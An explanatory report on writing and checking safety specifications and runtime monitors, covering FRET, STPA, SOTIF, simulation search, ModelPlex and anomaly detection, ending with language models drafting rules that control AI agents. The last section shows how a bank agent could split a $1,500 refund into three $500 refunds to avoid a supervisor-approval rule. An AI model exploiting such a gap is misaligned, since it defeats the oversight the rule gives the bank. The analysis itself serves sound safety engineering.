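Small differences in wording can change what a rule requires. In *Plenty to FRET About*, Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026) used FRET for a robot that helps people dress. One rule begins with "upon" and requires the robot to stop immediately when it loses track of the user. The formula FRET generates applies only at the moment when tracking is lost. Taken alone, it would let the robot stop for one step and then move again while the user was still untracked. Replacing "upon" with "whenever" would forbid this.

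The team started from 146 requirements in ordinary English, based on an earlier hazard analysis of the robot, and ended with 117 distinct FRETISH requirements. They had to split some requirements, and found that others were duplicates. The work took ten weeks and about ten hours of discussion with an expert on the robot. The team also had to replace vague words with numbers, so "timely" became 30 seconds in one rule, and "a high level of accuracy" became a probability of at least 0.9.

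Translation can also lose part of a requirement. One English sentence required the robot to listen for the user's speech while playing audio, and another required it to stop the audio when the user spoke. Both became the same formula, which covers only what the robot must do once it detects speech. A robot that never detected speech would satisfy the formula vacuously.

FRET's realizability check found a conflict in the rules for communication. One rule required the robot to confirm a command immediately if it was ambiguous or risky. Two others required the robot to use more than one channel before confirming if the speech was incomplete or there was too much background noise. If a command is both ambiguous and incomplete, the robot has no time to use a second channel. Chakraborty and colleagues propose a correction but do not report whether it removed every conflict.

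The check also found missing assumptions about the robot's initial state in four of the six categories of requirements. It timed out in other places and crashed once. The check ignores probabilities. The team ran it on each category separately, so it could have missed conflicts between requirements in different categories.

NASA's *FRET* page describes version 3.0, an open-source release that can check requirements for conflicts, generate test cases from them and measure how well the tests cover them. A NASA tutorial lists a connection to Copilot, a tool for monitoring C programs as they run. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) describes four case studies whose requirements were used in model checking, theorem proving and runtime verification. According to *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models* (2025), engineers still have to rewrite their English requirements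 as FRETISH by hand and match its terms to the variables in the software.

### Hazards that have no name in the specification

Each of these checks works with the terms and assumptions already written down. For example, *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) explains that a proof that a drone obeys the rules of the air depends on whether the formulas capture the intended meaning and the model represents the real drone.

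Some requirements lose part of their meaning when engineers make them checkable. Under the requirements for NASA's aircraft model, pilots must still find it acceptably easy to fly after certain failures. This is a subjective rating, so Backes and colleagues replaced it with precise conditions, such as keeping the average signal to each control surface within limits. They considered these conditions necessary for good handling, but an aircraft could meet them and still be hard to fly.

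A hazard that nobody has named is even harder to find with these checks. If the engineer makes all the repairs to the braking monitor, including an earlier braking point and a model with pedestrians, the rules can pass all five checks and the car can still hit a cyclist who comes out of a side street. The specification has no term for a cyclist, so a completeness check will not find that case missing, and a mutation tool has no cyclist code to delete. The vacuity check revealed that the model lacked pedestrians only because the engineer had already written a rule about them.

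## How can missing hazards and wrong environment models be found before deployment?

To find missing hazards, engineers have to look beyond the rules already written. They can start from the harm they want to prevent and work back to what the system might do to cause it. They can also compare the specification with outside evidence, such as simulated accidents, recorded runs or the real equipment. These methods have exposed real errors, but none can show that a specification is complete.

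### Working back from the harm

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis that Nancy Leveson, who worked on the TCAS requirements, developed at MIT. Analysts using older methods mostly look for components that might fail. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* that software usually contributes to accidents by doing exactly what its developers intended, in a situation where that is dangerous. STPA therefore treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not a component failed.

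Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps. For the car monitor they would go roughly like this:

1. Name the losses, which are outcomes that nobody involved will accept, such as an injury. Then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as "the car is too close to another road user". Reversing a hazard gives a constraint: the car must keep a safe distance from every other road user.
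2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and what feedback comes back. It would include the main controller, the monitor, the backup, the brakes and the radar. Each controller has a "process model", its picture of the thing it controls. The monitor's picture consists mainly of the distance d.
3. Take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. There are four ways. The backup might not brake when it should, brake when it should not (with a lorry close behind), brake too early or too late, or brake for too short or too long a time.
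4. Work out scenarios that explain each unsafe command. The backup might not brake for a cyclist because d measures only the distance to the vehicle ahead. Analysts also look for safe commands that have no effect, such as braking on ice.

Writing "every other road user" in the first step, rather than "the vehicle ahead", helps because it prompts the analyst to list those road users, but the analyst still has to remember to include cyclists.

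### A neural network in formation flight

Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, applied STPA to a hypothetical flight test. A neural network would fly a "wingman" aircraft into formation with a crewed lead aircraft, and a runtime assurance filter would keep the two apart and the wingman inside the test range. If u_des is the network's command, the filter sends the command u that solves

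minimise ‖u_des − u‖², subject to every safety constraint.

The monitor changes the command as little as safety allows. A safety pilot on board could take over at any time, and a second monitor would hand control to the pilot if the aircraft's speed, angle of attack or similar values left set limits.

The filter's rules are formal. The collision rule, for example, requires the distance between the aircraft to be at least a fixed minimum. The team wrote the hazards and requirements from STPA in ordinary English. They listed five losses: death or injury, damage on the ground, damage to the aircraft, the consequences of entering prohibited airspace, and a failed mission. Six hazards could lead to them. The aircraft could

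- come too close to another aircraft or the ground
- go out of control
- leave its permitted airspace
- manoeuvre hard enough to hurt the pilot or overstress the airframe
- lose the test data
- fail to carry out the planned operations.

The fourth came from the "do no harm" requirement for Auto GCAS. The filter's two main functions, avoiding collisions and keeping the aircraft within the range, directly address only the first and third.

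The team then went through the signals between the parts of the system. These are some of their results for the commands that the filter sends towards the flight controls:

| Unsafe control action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The filter sends a dangerous command | The new path runs through the lead's jet wash, the disturbed air behind it | The safety pilot must watch for this, because jet wash is outside the filter's scope |
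| The filter sends a dangerous command | The sender and receiver use different units for speed | Both must use the same units and format |
| The filter's command arrives too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | The filter must finish within part of the slot |
| The filter sends no command when one is needed | The crew switched it off, then on again when the aircraft were already too close | The interface must check the distance and warn the crew first |

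Like the cyclist in the braking example, jet wash has no term in the formula, so an aircraft can obey the distance rule and still lose control in another aircraft's jet wash. The team learned of this danger in interviews before they analysed any commands, and STPA then led them to ask what the filter would do about it.

Unlike the others, the last row came from asking systematically when a command might be missing. The analysis also showed that the crew needed to check, before each test, that the wingman was far enough from the lead and the range boundary for the filter to protect it. It revealed an unstated assumption that the boundary would change only while the safety pilot was flying.

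Several of the remedies rest on the assumption that the pilot will notice a problem in time. The team also assumed daylight, good visibility and no other traffic nearby except a photography aircraft. No flights followed that could have shown what the analysis had missed.

### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas state that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, and took less time and money. Other researchers' results support a weaker claim.

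Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and TCAS. The students worked in three groups, each using a different method on each system. One of the older methods, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), starts with each component and identifies how it could fail. The other, fault tree analysis, starts with an accident and traces the combinations of events that could cause it.

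| Method | Share of all reported safety requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer. The first column adds up to 100%, so it appears to show each method's share of the reported requirements. It does not show how many real requirements each method missed. The students were also beginners, and there were only nine group sessions.

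*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) compared two analyses of a car's forward collision avoidance system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22, with 13 in common. STPA missed eight hazards that FMEA found, which contradicts the handbook, and FMEA missed nine that STPA found.

The overlap also allows a rough guess at what both missed. If the two analyses were independent, the total number of hazards would be about

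21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 36,

which leaves five or six that neither found. (Biologists estimate fish populations this way, from the number of marked fish in a second catch.) Analysts are likely to overlook the same unusual hazards whichever method they use, so the real number could well be higher.

Leveson now writes that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, a method that asks what happens when a quantity such as flow or pressure departs from its design value. Leveson considers the best to be Jamal and colleagues' 2022 study of a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions before the plant opened, but missed a flaw involving a gas valve that later contributed to a hydrogen fire.

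STPA's lists can be very long. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items can grow exponentially, and *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, had to add a way of ranking its results. The results also depend on who does the analysis. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), five language models analysed the same three systems. The model that listed the fewest unsafe control actions averaged 45 per system, and the one that listed the most averaged 183.

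The evidence favours using STPA together with an older method, but it is too limited to show how much STPA adds when experts apply it to a large system.

### Known and unknown dangers in SOTIF

ISO 21448, a standard for car makers published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken, a topic known as "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. These dangers can come from specifications that leave out a situation, sensors that cannot cope with certain conditions, and misuse that designers could have foreseen. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions such as a failed sensor or a coding error.

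SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four classes, according to whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. The examples here are for the car monitor:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Braking behind a stopped car on a dry road | Braking behind a stopped car on ice |
| Unknown | An odd-shaped trailer that the radar happens to measure correctly | A lorry with overhanging pipes that the radar misses |

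Developers shrink the known unsafe class by redesigning the car or restricting where it drives. They shrink the unknown unsafe class by finding new scenarios, which then move to the known class. Nobody can count the scenarios that remain unknown, so the developer has to argue from analysis and testing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is one way to look for missing hazards. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) recommends it for finding dangerous interactions caused by either a failure or a deficiency in the intended function. Waymo's later recalls over school buses and flooded roads show that such deficiencies can remain after deployment even when a company uses hazard analysis.

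### Searching simulations for a crash

A computer can try far more situations than a team can discuss. In an automated search, a program varies the conditions of a simulation, scores how close each run came to disaster, and uses the scores to choose the next run. For the car monitor, the score could be the smallest margin by which the rule held:

margin = the minimum of d − d_min over the whole run.

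A negative margin means the car broke the rule. Suppose the car is approaching a stopped vehicle at 20 metres per second. The backup takes over at 35 metres, as before, because its designers assumed braking of 8 metres per second squared.

| Actual braking | Gap when the car stops | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 10 m | 0 m |
| 7 m/s² | 6.4 m | −3.6 m |
| 6 m/s² | 1.7 m | −8.3 m |
| 5 m/s² | None, the car crashes | −10 m |

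The search program tries weaker and weaker brakes because the margin falls as they weaken, and it soon finds a crash. It can do this only if the simulator lets the braking vary. If the simulator's programmer copied the braking value of 8 from the specification, every run will pass. Boeing's simulator tests of pilots' responses to MCAS had a similar problem, because the engineers left out the false alarms that would accompany a real sensor failure.

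The score can also repeat the specification's error. A simulated car that hits a cyclist from the side keeps a perfect margin because d has not changed. Engineers looking for missing hazards should therefore score the harm directly, for instance by the distance to the nearest person, and focus mainly on runs in which the car hits somebody but the monitor reports no violation.

*RL-STPA* (2026) combines STPA with systematic disturbances in simulation, for controllers that learn by trial and error. According to the paper, the method can miss rare cases, cannot guarantee finding every path to a loss, and assumes the simulation is faithful.

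### A payment system that disagreed with the real service

*Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) documents a wrong assumption that neither model checking nor simulation caught. The software, which had a formal specification but is not a runtime monitor, takes card payments at Dubray's restaurant in Washington state. It has to keep the till, the card terminal and the payment company, Finix, in agreement even when messages between them get lost.

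Dubray used AI agents to build a formal model of the software and its surroundings, and a model checker explored every state the model could reach. The main paths were correct, but the audit exposed seven gaps in how the software handled failures. In the most serious one, a staff member cancels a payment while the request is still on its way to Finix. The till records a cancellation, but the customer can still tap a card, and no later check finds the charge. Dubray reproduced three of the gaps by running the real code against a program that imitates Finix.

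Dubray then sent the same payment request twice to Finix's test service (sandbox). Finix rejected the duplicate, as expected. Its reply gave the original payment's identifier inside a web link and a text message, but the restaurant's code tried to read it from a separate field that the reply did not contain. The code could therefore never reach its procedure for recovering from a duplicate request.

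Further model checking or emulator runs would not have exposed this mistake, because the code, the model and the emulator all contained the same wrong assumption about the reply. Dubray calls this a "correlated oracle", meaning that the test contains the same error as the software it checks. The mistake had also produced a false alarm. One of the seven gaps was on the path that the real service made unreachable, so the lost payment that the model predicted could not happen that way.

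This is a single case in which the author audited his own software. He tested a sandbox rather than the live service, using one version of the interface and no physical card. Still, one request was enough to reveal the error. Engineers who build a monitor can likewise test each important assumption, for example by measuring the car's braking on a wet road before entering a figure in the model.

Some requirements are known only to the people who run a system. An early version of Dubray's repair refunded certain charges automatically. The restaurant's owner objected because this would in effect have let every employee issue refunds. Only people with a separate login were supposed to do that, a rule no formal check could have found.

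### Replaying recorded data

A recording from a real run contains events that a simulator's programmer did not choose. Engineers can run a monitor's rules on the recording and investigate each alarm and each incident that raised no alarm. They can also change values in the recording to see how the software responds to bad input.

In *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* (2021), Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues tested robots and autonomous vehicles by replaying recorded messages with some values changed, then checking for software crashes and violations of safety rules. For an unmanned ground vehicle, the only mature system that came with a concrete safety specification, 22 of the 27 bugs were found only by checking the safety rules. Most of the systems had no testable safety specification, so the team worked out simple rules from other documents and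 from normal behaviour.

Some of the errors were in the safety checks themselves. The ArduPilot drone software limited speed in each of two directions, but not overall speed. With a limit of 10 metres per second, a drone moving at 8 metres per second both north and east passes each check, but its overall speed is √(8² + 8²) ≈ 11.3 metres per second. This happened in ordinary runs, without any altered data. In several systems a negative speed command caused a violation, possibly because the software only checked that the number was below the limit. With a limit of 10, a command of −30 would pass this check, but the robot would reverse at 30.

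Replay uses recordings from the system's own sensors, so it repeats their errors, such as the wrong gap to the lorry with overhanging pipes. Finding such errors requires an independent measurement, such as the radar near Boston that recorded how aircraft moved after TCAS advisories, or a search for incidents, such as the European monitoring of TCAS events. Replay also cannot show what would have happened if the monitor had intervened. It can show that the backup would have braked, but not that the lorry behind would have hit the car.

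### Learning the rules from examples

Software can also infer a temporal-logic rule from recorded traces, a technique called specification mining. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys methods that search for the shortest LTL formula that accepts every good trace and rejects every bad one. The formula has to be short because a long one could list the differences between the example traces and would be useless on new data.

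Bad examples are hard to get because collecting them could mean crashing cars. If there are only good examples, the shortest formula that fits them is "true", which accepts everything. Some methods therefore look for the strictest formula of a given length that accepts every example. For the car, such a method might learn the smallest gap in the recordings as its limit. If the drivers never came closer than 14 metres, the monitor would raise an alarm at a harmless 12. If they often tailgated at 4 metres without an accident, it would accept 4 metres as safe. The learned limit only describes how the drivers behaved, so an engineer still has to decide whether it is the right one.

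Noisy data creates another problem, because the methods that handle it allow some mistakes and minimise the share of traces that the formula misclassifies. Suppose 5 out of 1,000 recordings show a dangerous event. The formula "true", which never raises an alarm, misclassifies only those five, an error rate of 0.5%, so a method that tolerates 1% could return it. Mined rules are still useful as suggestions for an engineer to question, and a surprising one may reveal a pattern that nobody had written down.

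### How many miles would be enough?

Test driving can reveal a hazard that nobody has named, because the road supplies it. The difficulty is the distance. If a dangerous event happens at an average rate of λ per mile, the chance of driving n miles without seeing one is

e^(−λn).

To rule out a given rate at 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, which gives

n = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

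Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column assumes a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day.

| Rate to rule out | Miles needed with no event | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 million miles | 30 million | 300 days |
| Once in 100 million miles | 300 million | About 8 years |

At the high end of Cruise's estimate, a collision like its 2023 one would recur once in 10 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have only a 5% chance of driving 30 million miles without a repeat. Driving that far without one would therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is lower. If one repeat occurred, the fleet would need to drive about 47 million miles to reach the same conclusion.

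The calculation assumes that events are independent and happen at a constant average rate, that someone recognises every event, and that the test miles resemble the miles the cars will drive later. For example, thirty million miles in dry Phoenix provide little evidence about driving on ice. The calculation also assumes that the software stays the same. Waymo's August 2025 update caused its cars to start driving past stopped school buses, so the earlier miles provided no evidence about that behaviour. A developer can argue that the earlier miles remain valid after a small change, but that argument depends on an analysis of the change, and the analysis can overlook the same hazards as the original specification.

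## Can a monitor detect that its own assumptions have failed?

Analysis and testing before deployment miss some false assumptions, and others become false later, as brakes wear or software changes. A monitor can check some of its assumptions while the system runs. Such checks have worked in simulation and on a small robot. They help much less when no sensor can detect whether the assumption holds, or when the alarm comes too late for any response to work.

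### Writing the assumptions down

The proof of A1, …, An, S ⊢ R takes A1 to An for granted. Rushby proposes that engineers write out each assumption in the safety argument and treat it like any other claim. They can look for evidence that it is true, work out what could make it false and what would happen then, and build a monitor for it if sensors can measure it. Violating an assumption is not always dangerous, because the system may not be relying on it at the time. For example, weak brakes do no harm while the road ahead is empty. The right response can therefore be anything from a log entry to an immediate repair.

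Many published guarantees rest on assumptions that a monitor could not check as written. In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance, and report that researchers rarely specify assumptions in a precise, testable form. The papers often described sensing and perception too vaguely, and seldom stated what they assumed about neural networks.

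### An airliner with fuel in the wrong tanks

The choice of rule matters too. Rushby expects little benefit from monitoring the low-level requirements of flight software, which testing already covers well, and recommends monitoring rules that more directly concern the safety of the whole aircraft. The example is again the Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in 2005.

The aircraft, G-VATL, was flying from Hong Kong to London. About 11 hours after take-off, engine 1 lost power. The pilots suspected a leak, and a few minutes later engine 4 also began to lose power, according to the UK CAA's *Follow-up Action on Occurrence Report* (2007). They opened valves to feed the engines from other tanks, and engine 4 recovered. They landed in Amsterdam on three engines. Britain's air accident investigators, the AAIB (2005), recorded no injuries among the 311 people aboard.

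Two computers managed fuel transfer to the tanks that fed the engines, and the one that ranked as healthier was in charge. The AAIB's *Summary AAR 4/2007 Airbus 340-642 G-VATL* (2007) attributes the loss of automatic transfer to failed outputs on that computer. The other may have ranked as even less healthy, which would have prevented a handover, according to the AAIB's *AAR 4/2007 Airbus 340-642, G-VATL* (2014). The aircraft's warning logic still counted one computer as working.

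The aircraft's actual requirements were not in formal logic. The table compares four possible rules, of which the last two follow Rushby's suggestions.

| Rule | Verdict during the flight |
|---|---|
| When a feeding tank runs low, the computer commands a transfer | Satisfied |
| When a feeding tank runs low, the pumps eventually run | Inconclusive, however long the monitor waits |
| The pumps run at least once an hour | Violated after an hour without pumping |
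| Each feeding tank always holds a minimum amount of fuel | Violated as soon as one falls below it |

The monitor also has to measure the right thing. The computer was giving correct commands, so a monitor that read only those commands would have detected no fault. It needed readings from the pumps or tanks that reached it without relying on the failing computers.

### How ModelPlex compares each step with a proof

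Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a way to derive assumption monitors from a formal proof. In their main example, a controller regularly measures the level x in a water tank and sets the flow f. The level must stay between 0 and a maximum m. The method has four steps:

1. Engineers write a model of both the controller and the physics. The controller may choose any flow from −1 (draining the tank) to (m − x)/ε, where ε is the longest time until its next decision. The level then changes at the rate f.
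2. A theorem prover establishes that every run of this model that starts within the limits stays within them.
3. The prover derives a formula for testing whether the model could get from one measured state to the next. It does this by trying to prove that the model always can. That is not true in general, so some conditions remain unproved, and these become the monitor.
4. While the real system runs, the monitor puts each new pair of measurements into the formula. If they fail, the proof no longer covers what is happening, and a fallback takes over.

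For the tank, if the level goes from x to x⁺ in time t, the formula requires

−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, x⁺ = x + f·t, 0 ≤ t ≤ ε, x ≥ 0 and x⁺ ≥ 0.

Suppose the tank holds at most 100 litres and contains 98. Each second, the controller decides how much water to add, and it may add up to 2 litres. If it adds 1, the next reading should be 99. A reading of 99.5 means water is coming in from somewhere the model does not include, perhaps through a leaking valve. A monitor that checked only the 100-litre limit would not raise an alarm until the tank overflowed.

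ModelPlex divides the work among three monitors:

| Monitor | When it runs | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | Before a command takes effect | Does the proved model allow this command? |
| Model monitor | After the next measurement | Could the modelled system have produced this change? |
| Prediction monitor | Before a command takes effect | Will the system stay safe until the next check if the physics differs from the model by up to a stated amount? |

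If the system starts in a permitted state and every pair of measurements passes the model monitor, every measured state is safe. This holds even if nobody has verified the controller's code. When a pair fails, the system is still safe at that moment if the prediction monitor passed one step earlier, the physics stayed within the stated bound, and the check came on time. Mitsch and Platzer explain that no method can guarantee safety if reality can differ from the model without limit. The guarantee also requires measurements to be correct, or within the error the model allows.

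### Tests on a small robot

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) built *VeriPhy*, a set of tools that turns a model proved safe into machine code, with proofs that the conversion preserves safety. They tested the result on a wheeled robot with a laser distance sensor and a top speed of 25 centimetres per second. The robot made a decision at least every 0.22 seconds, so the model allowed it to keep driving only if it had at least 0.22 × 25 = 5.5 centimetres of free space.

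The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle. With a correct controller, it stopped a few centimetres short. A deliberately faulty controller made the robot speed up near the obstacle, but the controller monitor overrode it at about 4.6 centimetres, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away.

False assumptions about the surroundings were harder to handle. In simulation, the physical monitor detected large sensor disturbances and an obstacle that moved to cause a collision. The paper's text reports that the fallback kept the simulated robot safe, but a caption describes collisions caused by the environment. Either way, Bohrer and colleagues do not guarantee that the fallback is safe once the physical assumptions fail. Their theorem also assumes correct sensing, but the robot's sensor detected obstacles about 94% of the time.

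The physical monitor was deliberately loose, to avoid false alarms over small deviations. It required only enough free space for the rest of the current decision cycle. If the robot is 60 centimetres from a stationary obstacle and drives at full speed for 0.2 seconds, it should then be 55 centimetres away. A reading of 50 centimetres would mean that the obstacle is approaching as fast as the robot is driving, but the monitor would accept any reading of at least 0.5 centimetres (25 cm/s × 0.02 s). The robot may still drive when 6 centimetres remain, and it would then collide with the approaching obstacle before the next check.

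### A correct alarm that comes too late

The same problem can affect a car whose monitor raises the alarm at the first sign of trouble. Suppose the model assumes that full braking slows the car by at least 6 metres per second squared. During full braking, its speed must then fall by at least 0.6 metres per second every tenth of a second. The car is doing 25 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle, and the backup starts braking at the calculated stopping distance:

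25² / (2 × 6) ≈ 52 metres.

A tenth of a second later, the speed has fallen by only 0.3. The monitor correctly reports that the assumption is false. But the car is slowing at only 3 metres per second squared, so from 25 metres per second it needs

25² / (2 × 3) ≈ 104 metres.

It will hit the stopped vehicle at about 18 metres per second, or 40 miles per hour. Switching to the fallback achieves nothing, because the fallback uses the same brakes and is already applying them fully.

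The monitor could not have detected the fault earlier because the car had not needed to brake hard. A short brake test, which Koopman and colleagues suggest for choosing a following distance, could have revealed the fault. At 150 metres, the car would still have had room to stop.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, recommends specifying each monitored assumption along with the signal that measures it, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has to confirm or resolve the problem. Writing down a deadline for the car's braking assumption would have exposed the flaw during design, because no braking response can work if the first test comes at 52 metres. It also recommends watching for slow deterioration, such as a safety filter that intervenes more and more often.

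A response is more likely to work if it does not depend on the failed assumption. For example, CP112E, the correction to TCAS II, lets the system reverse one crew's advisory when the other crew does not follow its own. For the Boeing 777 with the faulty accelerometers, Rushby suggests switching the autopilot to another source of air data. The monitor also may not need to identify the exact fault. Rushby notes that a NASA diagnosis system for jet engines had only four actions to choose from: do nothing, reduce power, shut the engine down, or discharge its fire extinguisher.

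### Sensor noise and false alarms

The car example assumed perfect speed readings. If each reading can be wrong by 0.1 metres per second in either direction, the measured fall in speed can be wrong by 0.2. To avoid false alarms, the monitor has to accept a fall that is 0.2 smaller than expected. Some weak brakes will then pass the check, but comparing readings further apart reduces the problem:

| Time between readings | Smallest fall accepted | Weakest braking that could pass | Distance covered at 3 m/s² |
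|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 0.4 m/s | 2 m/s² | 2.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 2.8 m/s | 5.2 m/s² | 12 m |
| 1 s | 5.8 m/s | 5.6 m/s² | 23.5 m |

Waiting a full second makes the check much more precise, but uses up almost half of the 52 metres.

Mitsch and Platzer include expected noise in the model before they prove anything. This prevents alarms over ordinary sensor errors, but the controller has to leave a larger margin, for example by stopping the inflow to the tank earlier. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes experiments to find suitable margins for Autoware, a software package for self-driving vehicles. The experiments test in simulation how accurately the real program follows a simpler model that has been proved safe.

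Other assumptions are about probabilities, so no single reading can refute them. Suppose a safety argument assumes that the radar misses the vehicle ahead in 1% of scans. A monitor can test this by placing an imaginary bet that the true rate is 5%. It starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 5 after each miss (5% divided by 1%) and by about 0.96 after each detection (95% divided by 99%). The monitor can raise an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If the 1% assumption is true and the scans are independent, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. If the true rate is 5% and the radar scans ten times a second, the alarm comes after about ten seconds on average.

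Statisticians call such tests "anytime-valid", and two papers from October 2026 apply them to runtime monitoring. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* points out that a single model learned from limited data is almost certainly a little wrong, so an alarm saying that it is wrong reveals almost nothing. The paper instead monitors robust models, which allow for uncertainty in the probabilities. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* covers barrier certificates, mathematical functions used to show that a system stays out of unsafe states if its motion meets certain conditions. The monitor looks for statistical evidence that the observed motion no longer meets those conditions.

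### Using a model to reach verdicts earlier

A model of the system can also help a monitor predict violations. In *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification of Finite- and Infinite-State Systems*, Tian (2022) builds monitors from a temporal-logic rule and a model. Besides true, false and inconclusive, these monitors can return "out of model", which means the model could not have produced the observed events.

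Tian's example is a factory line on which bottles pass through three positions. A machine adds a red ingredient at position 0 and a green one at position 1, and every bottle at position 2 must contain both. An ordinary monitor must wait until a faulty bottle reaches position 2. In Tian's model, a missing ingredient cannot appear later by itself, so the monitor returns "false" as soon as a bottle leaves position 0 without the red one. It can also infer a fault in a filling machine that no sensor observes directly.

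An early verdict is only as reliable as the model. If a worker added the red ingredient by hand at position 1, the bottle would be fine and the prediction would be wrong. The sensors would then report an ingredient that the model rules out, and the verdict would change to "out of model". A monitor can detect a false assumption this way only if the sensors report something that the model rules out.

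The method also requires more computation. Tian proves that monitoring under assumptions is, in general, as hard as model checking. For systems with a finite number of states, software can do much of the computation in advance and generate a state machine to run on the device.

### Unobservable assumptions and shared inputs

Some assumptions are hard or impossible to monitor directly. Rushby thinks this was true of the Boeing 777's assumption that at most one accelerometer was faulty, because software cannot always detect a faulty component. In that case, though, the maintenance computer had recorded the earlier failure. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) examines the problem for learned controllers in mobile phone networks. If someone tampers with the measurements, a safe run and a dangerous one can produce the same readings, so the monitor may be unable to determine whether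 to switch to the backup.

A sensor that works correctly can cause a similar problem when the monitor and the controller both rely on it. Suppose the car's software calculates speed from wheel rotation. If the wheels lock on ice, they stop turning almost at once while the car slides on at nearly full speed. The measured speed falls by far more than 0.6 metres per second in a tenth of a second, so the monitor registers the brakes as working very well. An accelerometer would reveal the error because it does not depend on the wheels.

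Learned systems can share errors in less visible ways. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of AI models that predict the consequences of actions, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that when one such model both helps to choose actions and evaluates them, both functions can fail together because they share data and internal representations. For instance, a model that has lost track of an obstacle may propose a path through it and then rate that path as clear.

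### Anomaly detection

An anomaly detector compares the system's behaviour with a record of normal behaviour and reports differences, so nobody needs to state the assumption. Rushby describes detectors that record the order in which parts of a program run, or relationships between values that always held during testing. Rushby recommends learning these from tests rather than deriving them from the program's code. A detector derived from the code would share any false assumption built into it, whereas engineers would probably have noticed and corrected any faulty behaviour that occurred in a test.

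This approach might catch a problem that nobody had thought of, but an anomaly is not necessarily dangerous. If a car never braked harder than 4 metres per second squared during testing, its detector would report a safe emergency stop at 8. The detector would also miss worn brakes while the car followed another at a normal distance, because nothing would look unusual until the driver ahead braked. Rushby therefore suggests logging an anomaly without starting a repair when the cause is more likely to be a harmless situation that was not tested. Engineers can then use the logs to find situations they have not tested enough.

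Automatic responses to anomalies can do harm, as when the displays of American Airlines Flight 903 went blank because the software classified a real roll rate as implausible. They can also help by accident. The Cruise car in San Francisco stopped dragging the pedestrian because its software detected a wheel turning at an abnormal speed, not because it detected a person underneath.

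## Can language models write specifications for monitors, including monitors of AI agents?

Most of the checks described so far need rules in a formal language, and people often make mistakes when they write them. Language models can now draft such rules quickly, including rules that control AI agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools such as a payment service. Rules drafted this way have helped find hundreds of real bugs, but a rule can match its English source exactly and still allow the harm it was meant to prevent.

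### From an English sentence to a formula

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a typical process. The software splits a policy document into individual rules and sets aside any that the formal language can't express, such as a duty to act in the customer's best interest. It translates the rest into formulas using a list of the agent's tools and their inputs. A compiler checks each formula, and if it finds an error, the software uses the error message to try again.

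Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Basic Specifications?*, studied a similar loop for C programs, in which six language models proposed specifications and a verification tool tested them. Most of the mid-range and stronger models could write advanced statements such as axioms, which the tool accepts without proof. Chen and colleagues warn that a badly chosen axiom can invalidate the whole verification. For example, two contradictory axioms would let the tool prove anything.

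Three common ways to score a translation are to check its syntax, compare it with a reference formula, or run it on test traces with known verdicts. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* contains an example on which these scores can differ. The English requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the accompanying rule allows a refund only if amount < 500. A syntax check would miss this error, but a test with a refund of exactly $500 would catch it.

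| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Is the syntax valid? | Pass |
| Is it equivalent to the reference, amount ≤ 500? | Fail, because they differ at exactly $500 |
| Does it give the right verdict for refunds of $100, $499 and $900? | Pass |

None of these tests can find a hazard that the English sentence leaves out. One of AWS's sample rules for a bank's customer-service agent requires a supervisor's approval for any refund of more than $500. As a formula, this is roughly

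□ (refund > 500 → a supervisor approved this charge in the last 30 minutes).

The translation is faithful, but it would let an agent refund a $1,500 charge in three parts of $500 without approval, while staying within the bank's separate limit of three refunds an hour. An expert's reference formula for the same sentence would have the same gap. Anyone labelling test traces according to the sentence would mark the three refunds as correct.

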